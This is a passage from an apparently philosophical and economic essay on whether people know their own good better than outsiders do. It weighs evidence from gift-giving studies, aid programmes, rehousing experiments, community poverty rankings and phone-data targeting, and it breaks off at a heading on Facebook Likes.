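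Trusting it does not settle every comparison. A woman who loses her hearing at forty has known both lives, but she knows deafness as the loss of something she had. A man born deaf who gains hearing at forty knows sound as something strange he has to learn to interpret. They may disagree about which life is better without either being mistaken about their own experience. This is an actual case of Sobel's problem. Their reports of how their present lives are going are more reliable. A deaf man can say that he is happy at home and miserable at work because nobody there signs, and his employer can act on this without deciding whether it is better to hear.

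People can also know that their present situation is bad enough to justify a change whose outcome they cannot foresee. Rachel McKinnon notes that many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition, and argues that someone in that position may rationally choose to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like.

Doctors prefer to fit cochlear implants before the age of three, when a child is too young to say what life is like with or without one, so parents have to decide. Many parents of deaf children can hear. They know the hearing life that an implant might bring closer, but not the life their child would have in a Deaf community. Deaf adults cannot predict how the child would turn out, but they can describe what that community offers, which the parents are unlikely to learn from a doctor or from their own experience.

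## What happens when others choose: gifts, aid and housing

Parents have to choose for a young deaf child, but people also choose for adults who could choose for themselves. Relatives buy them presents, governments send them food, and housing offices move them to new flats. If the access claim is true, adults should usually end up better off with their own choices than with other people's, and the difference should be smaller when the person choosing knows them well.

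### Christmas presents

Presents are a convenient test because they have prices. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, points out that someone who spends $10 on a present can usually do no better than buy what the recipient would have bought with the $10. But if the recipient doesn't know what is available, or doesn't fully know her own tastes, a giver who knows her "better than she knows herself" may find something she values at more than it cost. If most presents were like that, the access claim would be doubtful.

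Waldfogel asked economics students at Yale about the presents they had received in 1992. In January, 86 students estimated that givers had spent an average of $438 on them, and said they would have paid $313 for the same things. In March, 58 students named, for each present, the sum of money that would have been just as good. Excluding cash, the average value was 84 per cent of the price. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the true loss probably lies between the two surveys' results. Waldfogel concludes that giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of presents.

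The March survey also recorded who gave each present. In the table, the third column is the average of the percentages for individual presents, and the fourth is the total value of each group's presents divided by their total price.

| Giver | Presents other than cash | Average value as % of price | Total value as % of total price | % who gave cash or a gift certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 8 | 92 | 95 | 0 |
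| Friend | 31 | 99 | 87 | 6 |
| Parent | 113 | 87 | 98 | 10 |
| Sibling | 49 | 86 | 83 | 6 |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64 | 63 | 14 |
| Grandparent | 15 | 63 | 74 | 42 |

Friends do so well in the third column partly because students valued two of their presents at more than three times the price. On either measure, aunts, uncles and grandparents chose worse than people closer to the students. This supports the part of the access claim about "those close by", though some of the groups are tiny. Grandparents also seem to have realized how little they knew about what the students wanted, since they gave cash far more often than anyone else.

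Waldfogel told the students to ignore sentimental value, so his figure leaves out much of what makes a present good. A student may treasure a scarf from her grandmother that she would never have bought. But an offer from a housing office has no sentimental value, so a figure that excludes it is more relevant to planners.

More seriously, nobody asked the students what their own purchases were worth to them by March. If they valued their December purchases at only 90 per cent of the price, their parents would have chosen about as well as they did. The survey also assumes that each recipient's valuation is correct, so it could not detect a present that was better for her than she realized.

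Economists have argued ever since about whether presents lose or gain value, and Bruegel's *The microeconomics of Christmas* (2018) still treats the subject as controversial. One later estimate put the loss at just over 7 per cent for goods and over 14 per cent for gift cards. The larger loss for gift cards is surprising, because a card leaves more of the choice to the recipient.

### Food or money

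A government, like a distant uncle, can also give cash when it knows little about a family. One family may need to mend a roof and another to pay school fees, and with cash neither has to explain this to an official. Cash therefore lets people act on what they know about their own good even if the transfer claim is true.

Governments that give food instead of cash often fear that poor families would waste the money or eat badly. If families given cash ended up worse off than similar families given goods of the same value, that would count against the access claim.

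Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, looked for such an effect in a Mexican food programme. Some randomly chosen villages received monthly boxes of food, others received cash and a third group received nothing. According to J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, the boxes held corn flour, rice, beans, pasta, biscuits, fortified powdered milk and vegetable oil, and a few extras such as tinned fish or chocolate powder. Local shops typically sold all of these items.

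A box like this may barely change what a family eats. A family that spends 1,000 pesos a month on food and receives a box worth 200 can spend 200 pesos less in the shops and buy shoes with the money, just as if the box had been cash. Economists call such a gift infra-marginal. But if the box holds 40 pesos' worth of powdered milk and the family would have bought only 10 pesos' worth, the family ends up with more milk than it would have chosen. Cunha found that the boxes were infra-marginal for food as a whole, but that individual items varied a great deal.

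An earlier version of *Testing Paternalism* reports that families given cash did not spend it on vices, and finds little evidence that the boxes led families to eat more than they would have with cash. The boxes had a higher nominal value than the cash but were worth about the same to recipients, so some value was lost, as with the students' presents.

These results are evidence against the usual reason for giving food, but they are a weak test of the access claim. The officials filled the boxes with things that families mostly bought anyway, so they hardly tried to improve on the families' own choices. The trial also compared consumption and health, and a family can eat equally well under either scheme but still find life easier under one of them.

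Goods can do better than cash for reasons unrelated to who knows best. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2015), in *The Price Effects of Cash versus In-Kind Transfers*, used the same programme to study local prices. Both kinds of aid increase demand, but food aid also increases the local supply. As they expected, prices fell in villages that received food relative to those that received cash, which helps people who buy food and hurts farmers who sell it. Services may also be better than cash where people can't buy them locally, as with health care in a village without a clinic. Mill's exception for education does depend on who knows best, because people who don't feel they need education might spend the money on something else.

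The value lost by choosing for people also depends on how much the giver decides. Waldfogel cites calculations from 1977 in which American food stamps and rent supplements lost none of their value to recipients, while public housing and public medical insurance lost between 5 and 39 per cent. The exact figures are doubtful, because the economists assumed how willing recipients were to swap one good for another instead of asking them. But the pattern makes sense, since a tenant with a rent supplement can look for a flat near her friends instead of having to take the one she is offered, as she would in public housing.

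### From Bethnal Green to Greenleigh

After the Second World War, many families moved from the crowded streets of Bethnal Green, in east London, to a new public estate at Debden in Essex. In *Family and Kinship in East London* (1957), the sociologists Young and Willmott argued that such moves separated families from relatives they relied on, and that planners had failed to understand this loss. In Bethnal Green, three generations often lived within a few minutes' walk of one another. Mothers and married daughters were especially close, and relatives looked after babies, nursed the sick and lent money.

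Young and Willmott counted how often couples on the estate, which they called Greenleigh, saw their own and each other's parents, brothers and sisters. Wives reported about 17 contacts a week before the move, 3 in 1953 and 2.4 in 1955. Husbands' contacts fell from 15 to 3.3. The families had also gained a great deal. The Spectator's *Mum and Her Satellites* (1957), a review of the book, mentions gardens, country air and an end to sharing a lavatory with two other families. But the wives were lonely, and the fare back to Bethnal Green was expensive.

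Young and Willmott wanted the authorities to rebuild the old districts instead of moving people out. They wrote that rehousing should meet people's needs "as people themselves assess their own", which is close to the access claim. The Spectator's reviewer agreed with much of this but wondered whether Young and Willmott had assumed that people who saw Mum every day liked doing so.

The historian Jon Lawrence later went back to the surviving interview notes. In *Inventing the 'Traditional Working Class'* (2016), he argues that Young and Willmott had such firm ideas about working-class community that they dismissed people who contradicted them as exceptions. One young haulage worker had told Young that he preferred Debden for its clean air and the chance to garden. Young was surprised when a woman in Bethnal Green assumed he would agree that people don't bother much with their in-laws. Aaronovitch,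 in *Would you have stayed in London's 'tight knit' communities?*, describes how Lawrence interpreted such material in a later book. The notes contain many complaints about interfering neighbours and stifling relatives. When one daughter moved far from her mother, Young put it down to unspoken resentment of the mother for going out to work.

Young and Willmott were outsiders too, and they could misjudge what was good for people while claiming to represent people's own view of it. In 1968 a ships' plumber on Tyneside complained about this habit to another researcher, who he said wanted to "look at us as one group" when the men all had different opinions (Lawrence 2015, *The Voice of the People?*).

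Notes from only 37 interviews survive, and Lawrence accepts that they do not support strong conclusions. Researchers of that period mostly wrote by hand, and paraphrased what people said or kept only what they thought valuable. Such notes would tend to favour Young's view of Bethnal Green, so the complaints in them are more convincing. The numbers of contacts before the move are also uncertain because they must come from memory. The interviews at Debden began in 1953, and the twelve couples whose records survive had moved there between 1948 and 1951.

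Even if the contacts fell as steeply as the figures suggest, it is unclear whether the families were worse off overall. To find out, someone would have had to follow similar families who stayed. The notes also suggest that staying was not always a choice. Bethnal Green had separate borough and county housing lists, and several people mistakenly thought that being on the list for a local flat also put them on the list for a house outside London. A researcher might easily have concluded that these people preferred to stay.

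### Moving to Opportunity

An American experiment called Moving to Opportunity supplied the comparison that was missing in London. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 poor families living in public housing in very poor districts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first received vouchers towards private rent, which they could use only in areas where fewer than 10 per cent of residents were poor. The second received vouchers without this limit, and the third received nothing from the programme.

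Ludwig (2012), in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, found that 10 to 15 years later, adults who had been offered vouchers had better physical and mental health than those who had not. They also reported being happier when asked whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. He estimates that living in a district with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised happiness by as much as the gap in happiness between people whose incomes differ by $13,000. The average income in the group without vouchers was only $20,000. But the moves did not improve adults' earnings or employment.

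Only about 6 per cent of the families gave finding a job as one of their two main reasons for wanting to move, while more than three quarters named getting away from gangs and drugs. Judged by economic results, the programme would have been called a failure, but the families' own reasons were a better guide to what the move would do for them than a planner's interest in jobs would have been. This is good evidence for the access claim but none for the tacitness claim, since the families had no trouble stating their reasons.

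Parents may have known less about what would be good for their children than about what would be good for themselves. Nearly half had hoped for better schools, but Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013) found that the vouchers had no effect on young people's schooling or physical health. On some other measures, girls in the families offered vouchers did better and boys did worse.

The families had all volunteered to move, so the experiment cannot show whether reluctant people would also have gained. Even among volunteers, only 48 per cent of those with restricted vouchers and 63 per cent of those with ordinary ones used them to move. The others may have looked at the homes available and decided they were better off staying, or they may have failed to find a landlord who would accept them.

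### Help with the search in Seattle

Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*. They worked with the housing authorities of Seattle and the surrounding county. The 712 low-income families in the study each had a child under 15 and had just been issued a rent voucher they could use anywhere in the area. Most such families end up in districts where poor children have tended to stay poor as adults, even when better districts nearby cost no more.

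In the first trial, half the families got the standard briefing. The others were also offered a "navigator", who spent about six hours with each family on average. The navigator helped with application papers and bad credit records and looked for willing landlords. The programme also paid some deposits and fees. It raised the share of families who moved to a district with good prospects for children from 15 to 53 per cent.

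A second trial tested parts of the programme separately. The figures are percentage-point increases relative to families who got only the standard briefing.

| What families were offered | Increase in moves to better districts |
|---|---|
| Information, and money if they moved to such a district | 8.9 (could be chance) |
| Information, money and a little help with the search | 13.8 |
| The full programme | 40.8 |

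Information did not make a large difference, which suggests that families had not stayed away because they did not know which districts were good. Six hours of help persuaded many of them to leave their old districts, which suggests that attachment had not kept them there either. In long interviews, families said that earlier failed searches had left them pessimistic about finding anything in a better area. They had little time to search, and the navigators saved them time and changed their minds about what was possible.

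An official who had inferred these families' preferences from their choices would have got many of them wrong. The navigators knew which landlords had a flat free and how to present an application, but they did not know better than the families what a good life was. The families seem to have been happy with the outcome. When asked after moving, 64 per cent of those offered the programme were very satisfied with their neighbourhood, compared with 46 per cent of those not offered it. After three years, 59 per cent of the first group lived in a district with good prospects, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

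The navigators helped only with moves to districts the researchers had picked. Some families may have gone there because it was the easiest way to get any flat, though they could have left later and mostly did not. Unlike the couples who went to Greenleigh, the families who took part did not have to live further from their old homes than other families did. The Seattle results are therefore weak evidence that people would happily leave their relatives and friends behind.

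In the first trial, 47 per cent of families did not move to one of the chosen districts even with a navigator's help. Some may have faced obstacles that the navigators could not remove, and others may have had good reasons to live elsewhere. Researchers would have to ask the families, or follow them for some years, to find out which.

### How to test Ana's reluctance

Ana is more like a Greenleigh wife than a Seattle parent, because moving would take her across the city from the people she sees every day. But she also dreads packing, and she may be wrong about how hard it would be to settle in. The housing office could try to find out how much of her reluctance comes from knowing what is good for her.

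| What the office could find out | Her reluctance is more likely to track her good if | It is less likely to if |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she would move if someone else did the packing and paperwork | She still refuses | She accepts |
| How she feels after a month in the new district | She misses particular people more as time goes on | Her unease fades |
| What happened to tenants with similar ties to their street | Most lost touch with their neighbours and report worse lives | Most kept their friends or made new ones |
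| What her doctor thinks of the damp in her present flat | It is doing her little harm | It is making her lungs much worse |

The last row differs from the others because Ana could be right about her neighbours and still be better off moving. Her reluctance would then reflect a real benefit of staying but not the larger benefit of moving.

With enough tenants, the office could run a trial. Suppose it finds 200 who feel uneasy about moving, and offers half of them, chosen at random, the kind of help that families in Seattle received. These figures are invented. Of the 100 tenants without help, 10 move, and a year later the group rates its life satisfaction at 6.2 out of 10 on average. Of the 100 offered help, 50 move, and their group's average is 6.0. If the offer affected people's lives only by leading more of them to move, the difference of 0.2 between the groups comes from the extra 40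 per cent who moved:

(6.0 − 6.2) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = −0.5

Moving therefore left these extra movers half a point worse off on average, so their unease was justified, even though they set it aside as soon as someone offered to help. If the second group had averaged 6.4 instead, the extra movers would have gained half a point on average, and their unease would have been misplaced.

The calculation covers only tenants whose decision to move depended on the help. Ana might refuse even with help. The trial could not then show how she would have fared if she had moved, because nobody who refused as she did would have moved. To find out, the office would need to follow tenants who had to move, for instance because the council was about to demolish their building.

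## Poverty and well-being as defined by communities

The housing office chose the measure for its trial, which would ask tenants to rate their lives out of ten. Ana's neighbours might have chosen another, such as whether a tenant has someone to call on when she is ill. Governments make a similar choice when they decide who is poor. Many count a household as poor if its income, or the value of what it consumes, falls below a fixed line. Since the 1980s, some researchers have instead asked communities which of their members are badly off, and why.

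### Listing, sorting and explaining

Researchers call this participatory poverty assessment, and many of its methods come from the work of Robert Chambers at the University of Sussex. *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (Chambers 1994) contrasts these methods with earlier rapid surveys, in which outsiders mostly extracted information. With the newer methods, local people do more of the analysis and keep more control of the results.

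Residents first discuss what a good life and a bad life look like where they live, and list the signs of each. They then write each household's name on a card and sort the cards from the household living best to the one living worst. Finally, they explain the order. This can bring out criteria nobody mentioned in the opening discussion, because it is often easier to say why one family is worse off than another than to define a bad life.

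At first, researchers asked people to sort cards representing households by wealth. *Poverty and livelihoods* (Chambers, 1995) reports that villagers repeatedly insisted on wider criteria. In Asia and Africa, they counted households as badly off if someone was disabled or widowed, if the family could not bury its dead decently, or if it was "poor in people", with nobody to turn to for support. In 1994, residents of a village in Pakistan compared ways of earning a living by about 20 criteria. They listed time at home and being able to share their neighbours' joys and sorrows well before more income. Highly paid work in Dubai scored low, largely because it took people away from home and neighbours. The order in which people list things is only a rough guide to how much they care about them, but the low score for Dubai is better evidence because it came from comparing real options.

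The World Bank began sponsoring such assessments in the early 1990s, in countries including Ghana, Zambia and Kenya. Zambian villagers said that school fees were due at the worst time of year, when food was short, farm work was heavy and many people were ill. They also said that rude staff discouraged poor people from going to clinics, and the health ministry soon began training staff to behave better. This knowledge was local, but villagers could put it into words and a ministry could act on it.

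The Zambian communities consistently put health above education, and most did not raise education as a priority at all. They may have judged well, since a sick child learns little, or they may not have felt the lack of education, as Mill would have suspected. A list of priorities can't show which explanation is right, here or anywhere else people may have adaptive preferences.

According to Chambers, outsiders know more about whatever is microscopic, large in scale or far away, while poor people know more about what they observe every day and are "the only experts on their life experiences and priorities". He would presumably trust Ana's doctor about the damp and Ana about the neighbours on her stairs. To show how far priorities can differ from what outsiders expect, he cites Tony Beck's interviews with very poor people in West Bengal, in which 49 of 58 said they valued self-respect more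 than food. People can easily say this to an interviewer, so what they do when they are hungry is more convincing. During a famine in Darfur, a woman leaving her village mixed her millet seed with sand so that her hungry children would not eat it, because she hoped to come back and plant it.

### Two villages in Rajasthan

The economist N. S. Jodha found that villagers' criteria and an income survey could give opposite results. For three years in the 1960s he spent most of each month in two villages in the dry west of Rajasthan, and some years later he returned and followed up 95 farming households. *Poverty Debate in India* (1988) reports that real income per head had fallen by more than 5 per cent in 38 per cent of these households. The share below the poverty line had risen from 17 to 23 per cent.

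He then looked at signs of economic standing that the villagers themselves used. Several concerned patrons, the richer people on whom poor families relied for work, loans and somewhere to live. These figures are for the 35 households whose incomes had fallen:

| Sign | 1963–66 (%) | 1982–84 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone works as a labourer attached to a patron | 37 | 7 |
| The household lives on a patron's land | 31 | 0 |
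| It sells its produce only through patrons | 86 | 23 |
| Adults skip the third meal of the day in summer | 86 | 20 |
| It buys things with cash during slack-season festivals | 6 | 51 |
| Women and children regularly wear shoes | 0 | 86 |
| It regularly consumes milk | 34 | 6 |

Milk was the only item that had got worse, because a new marketing scheme led families to sell it instead of drinking it. Jodha also describes a woman labourer who came to collect her wages in 1978. Her employer tried to put her off by saying he had no change. She untied a knot in her sari and asked whether he needed change for a hundred rupees or fifty. In the 1960s, nobody in the village had been able to change a hundred-rupee note.

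The income survey could not show whether a family had to take orders from the person who lent it grain, or whether it had cash in the months when it needed some. It also missed what families had built up over many years, such as a solid house. Standard questionnaires even miss some income. In four other villages, long interviews recorded 11 per cent more income than a questionnaire did, because the questionnaire left out what people earned from common land.

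Chambers calls this result Jodha's paradox, but it is less secure than the name suggests. Jodha chose his indicators after villagers told him stories in 1978 that suggested the poor were doing better, so the indicators were likely to show improvement. His tables also leave out the households whose incomes rose. If those households improved even more, income would still be a fair guide to which families were doing better than others. Some gains came from public works that had little to do with a family's income. Piped water, for example, helped cut the number of people with guinea worm in the 95 households from 58 to 4. Jodha says his sample is too small to generalize from.

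Even allowing for these doubts, the families had gained a good deal of independence that the income figures did not show. This supports the access claim but weakens the tacitness claim, because every sign in the table could have been put on a questionnaire. The villagers could say what they meant by being better off, but researchers had not thought to ask. At most, this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

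### Ranking the neighbours in Indonesia

In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether residents could pick out poor households better than a survey could, which Jodha had not done. They studied 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods with an average of 54 households each. A government programme gave selected households a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, at about 30 per cent of households, and the researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood a method for selecting them.

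In 209 neighbourhoods, the government used a formula to predict how much each household consumed per person. The formula was based on 49 facts that surveyors recorded about the household, such as what its roof was made of, whether it had a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. In the survey data used to build it, the formula explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption on average.

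In another 214, residents decided at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall and labelled one end "poorest" and the other "most well-off". He held up two households' name cards, asked which household was better off, and hung the cards on the string. He then added the remaining cards one at a time, asking where each belonged. The ranking took about an hour and forty minutes, and people nearly always agreed.

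The remaining 217 neighbourhoods combined the two methods. After the meeting, surveyors visited the lowest-ranked households, visiting one and a half times as many as the programme could pay. The final recipients were then selected from these households using the formula.

The researchers had surveyed 5,756 households about their consumption beforehand. They counted an error when a household consuming less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, received nothing, or when one consuming more received the money. The formula got 30 per cent of households wrong, and the other two methods about 33 per cent. If the methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large a little less than one time in ten. All the methods missed about half the poor. The meetings did worse than the formula mostly with households near the line, and seem to have done at least as well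 with the very poorest. In a simulation of a larger programme paying about $10 a month, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent, and the meetings cut it to 32.0.

If being poor means consuming little, people who had lived next door for years judged who was poor slightly less accurately than a formula that used information about their neighbours' roofs and motorbikes. That counts against the access claim as it applies to "those close by".

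Residents nevertheless liked the meetings much better. Suggestion boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the formula and 0.6 under the meetings, and the share of neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate was 57 per cent under the formula and 94 per cent under the meetings. This doesn't show that the meetings chose the right people, because residents were no more satisfied with a list that differed from the formula's than with one that resembled it. They may simply have liked knowing that the decision was local.

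Questions the researchers asked before anyone mentioned the payments provide better evidence that the communities had a different idea of poverty. In each neighbourhood, a few households privately ranked one another from poorest to richest, and each placed itself on a six-step ladder. The table gives the average correlation between these rankings and the order each method produced.

| Compared with | Formula | Meeting | Both |
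|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings matched people's own ratings better than the formula did, but they matched consumption less well. Two results suggest that ignorance of what others consumed was not the only reason for the weaker match. The neighbours' private rankings helped predict a household's consumption even after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula, so the neighbours knew something that the surveyors did not. The meetings also seem to have started out at least as accurate as the formula and become less accurate as people tired.

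The neighbours seem to have used what they knew to judge something other than consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked those headed by widows as poorer, by about 10 places out of 100. They ranked households related to local leaders as better off, by about 9 places, perhaps because such families can expect help when something goes wrong. They also ranked large families as better off than small ones, which makes sense if sharing a home and kitchen lowers each person's expenses. They ranked families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, rather than penalising them for that spending.

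This gives some support to the access claim, since people who see a widow every day may know how precarious her life is even in a month when she eats well. But she and her neighbours may also share a conventional picture of poverty, and their agreement would not make it accurate. To check it, the researchers would have had to follow the households and see which ran into trouble.

The weights in the rankings were probably tacit. Before the ranking at each meeting, the facilitator asked people what distinguished poor households from rich ones, and they could list the differences. But probably no one could have said that being a widow was worth 10 places. The researchers worked this out from the rankings, much as the clerk learned from Ana's refusals. A government could use the same statistics to build a formula that predicts whom the neighbours would choose, instead of who consumes least.

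Governments can also let households apply for aid themselves, an approach called self-targeting. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues' later report, *Targeting the poor*, compared this with the formula and found that self-targeting reached poorer people and cost less to run. Households apparently knew enough about their own circumstances to decide whether applying was worth the trouble, and they could show what they knew by applying or not, without having to explain it.

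### Whose knowledge a meeting collects

An official may mistake the view of a village's most powerful residents for the view of the whole village. A labourer who lives on his patron's land, as nearly a third of Jodha's 35 families once did, is unlikely to contradict the patron in public about who deserves help.

Alatas and colleagues tested for capture by local leaders. At a random half of the meetings, they admitted at most seven people, whom the neighbourhood head had chosen. These small meetings made no more mistakes than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money when the community decided at an open meeting than when the formula did. Holding meetings in the daytime brought in more women but did not change the results. There was little sign of capture in these neighbourhoods, but the payment was only $3 and came once, and a house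 or a monthly pension would give people more reason to manipulate the process. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that people might also learn to manipulate it over time.

Neighbours can also be unjust when nobody has taken over the meeting. The anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford asked people in six countries what poverty is like. ATD Fourth World's *The hidden dimensions of poverty* (2019) quotes a Bangladeshi woman whose husband was killed by a tiger. People around her say she is a witch and brought the bad luck. An old woman in Tanzania says her neighbours leave her out of weddings because they know she can't contribute money. These neighbours know a lot about both women, but it would be unwise to let them decide alone whether either should get help. People at the Indonesian meetings showed no such prejudice against ethnic minorities, and ranked them as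 slightly poorer than others with the same consumption. That is reassuring about those neighbourhoods, but it is little evidence of how a village would treat a woman believed to be a witch.

What an agency has to offer can also influence the answers it gets. Villagers who know that their visitors dig wells have a good reason to talk about water, and the visitors may leave believing they have found a local priority. Chambers concedes that dealings between poor people and better-off outsiders affect what each learns from the other, and that he can't avoid some error when he generalizes about poor people's lives. The Zambian villagers' complaints about rude nurses are less open to this suspicion, because visitors from a bank don't usually deal with that problem.

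The Indonesian experiment partly addresses both worries. People ranked their neighbours in private before they knew about any money, and then produced a very similar order at meetings where they knew that the lowest-ranked households would be paid. Neither the money nor the presence of powerful neighbours seems to have changed the ranking much. But the facilitator had labelled the ends of the string, so everyone had to rank households on a single line from poor to well-off. If they had been free to choose, they might have wanted several lines, as the villagers who sorted cards for Chambers's colleagues apparently did.

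### Selecting recipients by phone in Togo

In 2020, when the pandemic made meetings impractical, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to poor people in the countryside, but it had no list of who was poor and its last census was nine years old. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it use phone data to choose recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

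The researchers first used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts. They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers and matched the answers to records of each person's phone use. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of use went with poverty and estimated how poor every other subscriber was. Its estimates correlated with the survey measures at between 0.41 and 0.46, so they explained only about a fifth of the variation.

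The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in those cantons. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed, in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme (% missed) | National simulation (% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts | 61 | 55 |
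| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68 | 60 |
| Informal workers, the programme's original rule | 78 | 76 |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59 | 48 |
| An up-to-date asset formula | no data | 37 |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than any other method available to the government at the time. An asset formula like Indonesia's would have done better nationally, but it would have required surveying every household. Aiken and colleagues recommend the phone method as a quick supplement to formulas and community meetings in a crisis, not as a replacement for them.

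The phone records also go out of date, as Hayek would have expected. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That almost cancelled the model's advantage over choosing recipients by district. The government could therefore keep using the method only if somebody kept surveying people.

Many poor people were left out before the model could assess them. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men had a phone but only 33 per cent of women did. Recipients also needed a voter card, and more than a quarter of those who tried to register failed. Among people in the data, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that comparison omits women without phones.

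The figures also depend on how the researchers defined "poor". In the rural comparison it meant a low score on an asset formula, and in the national one, low consumption. If the model selects a widow whose consumption is above the threshold, that counts as a mistake even if her neighbours would have ranked her near the bottom. The Togo results show that a planner can partly recover his own measure of poverty from phone records. Nobody tested whether he could recover the communities' measure, though the same method could in principle learn from neighbours' rankings if someone collected them.

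### From many local definitions to one measure

A ministry that wants to use local definitions has to compare places as well as people. A ranking shows who is worst off in one village, but the poorest family there may live better than an average family in the next. The Indonesian meetings had this disadvantage, but the headline figures don't reflect it because Alatas and colleagues fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood to make the comparison even. If they had also used the formula's information about differences between neighbourhoods, its lead over the meetings would have grown from 3 percentage points to 6.

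Several researchers have tried to build a common scale from local rankings. Ravnborg's *Developing regional poverty profiles* describes a procedure that grew out of fieldwork in Tanzania, where applying outsiders' criteria had seemed wrong. People in a sample of communities rank their households by well-being. Researchers draw indicators from the rankings, combine them into an index for the whole region, and check whether the index makes sense. Hargreaves et al. similarly turned the statements people made while ranking their neighbours into a numerical index of household wealth.

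Such an index gives a planner local knowledge, but combining villages can remove some of the local detail. Suppose people in one village rank widows 20 places lower than other households and landless families 5 places lower, because land there is poor and a widow has no claim on her husband's relatives. In the next village the land is good and relatives look after widows, so people rank widows 5 places lower and landless families 20. An index that averages the two villages ranks both kinds of household 12.5 places lower. It treats a widow with land and a landless couple as equally badly off, although people in each village rank them 15 places apart.

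ATD Fourth World and Oxford combined definitions through discussion instead of arithmetic. Their research took place in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all, 1,091 people met in separate groups, 665 of them people in poverty and the rest academics or practitioners, such as people who provide services. Each group listed the characteristics of poverty and sorted them into dimensions. In each country, a team that included people in poverty merged the lists and took the result back to members of the groups. Finally, 32 delegates spent a week comparing about 70 national dimensions, and ATD Fourth World reports that they ended up with nine:

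- disempowerment
- suffering in body, mind and heart
- struggle and resistance
- institutional maltreatment
- social maltreatment
- unrecognized contributions
- lack of decent work
- insufficient and insecure income
- material and social deprivation.

Only the last three resemble what official measures usually include. The others cover experiences like that of a Tanzanian farmer who pays one tax to bring his goat to market and another to take it home unsold. Delegates from very different countries agreed on all nine dimensions, which suggests that people's ideas of a bad life vary less than the variation claim might lead one to expect. But the delegates had met to find common elements, and a heading as broad as "suffering in body, mind and heart" would fit almost any bad life.

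Some local priorities became less prominent in the shared scheme. In rural Tanzania, the national team had counted lack of water and the oppression of women as dimensions of poverty in their own right. The shared scheme puts water under the environment and the treatment of women under identity, which are only factors that make poverty better or worse. The nine dimensions also have no weights. A ministry can learn from them that income and maltreatment both matter, but not how much income would make up for being humiliated at a government office. The Indonesian villagers made that kind of trade-off each time they placed a card.

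Even so, statisticians have begun to use the results. ATD Fourth World's *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, an account of a later webinar, reports that people in poverty helped France's national statistics institute design a questionnaire on institutional maltreatment in 2020. French practitioners had told the researchers that some people no longer dared to go to the town hall because of how staff treated them. A survey can measure how common this is nationally, but a mayor who wants to fix it still has to ask the people who stopped coming how they were treated.

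## Predicting personality, mood and life satisfaction from personal data

In Togo, researchers used phone records to estimate how poor people were. Others have used data from phones, social media and long surveys to predict how people would describe their own personality, mood or life satisfaction. If such predictions were accurate enough, a planner could learn much of what people know about themselves without asking them, which would count against the transfer claim.

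### How to build and test a prediction

Suppose the housing office wants to predict how satisfied its tenants are with their lives. It asks 2,000 volunteers to rate their lives out of ten and to share their digital footprints, the records they leave by using devices and online services. A program turns each footprint into numbers, such as how often the tenant crosses the city or phones someone after midnight. It then searches for a model, a way of combining these numbers that comes close to the ratings given by 1,600 of the volunteers.

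With hundreds of numbers for each person, a model can fit 1,600 ratings closely by luck, for example if the unhappiest volunteers all happen to phone the same pizzeria. The office therefore tests the model on the other 400 volunteers, whose ratings were not used to build it. If the model predicts those ratings well, the office can try it on tenants who have given no rating, as long as they resemble the volunteers.

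Researchers usually report the correlation, r, between the predictions and the real ratings. If r is 0.4, the share of the variation that the model explains is

R² = 0.4² = 0.16

Suppose tenants' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. An officer who predicted the average for every tenant would typically be off by 2 points. With the model, he would typically be off by about 1.8 points (2 × √(1 − 0.16)).

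Some of the remaining error comes from the questionnaire. Ana might rate her life at 7 today and 6 next week because she slept badly. If each rating is a stable level plus noise that is unrelated from one occasion to the next, the correlation between people's first and second ratings equals the share of the variation that is stable. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, take this figure to be 0.59 for life satisfaction. A model that predicted everyone's stable level exactly would then reach an R² of only 0.59, or an r of about 0.77. The office's model, with an R² of 0.16, would have explained 27 per cent of the variation that any model could explain.

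Even a model that predicted people's stable ratings perfectly would repeat any lasting mistake in them, such as Ana's contentment with the damp.

### Facebook Likes

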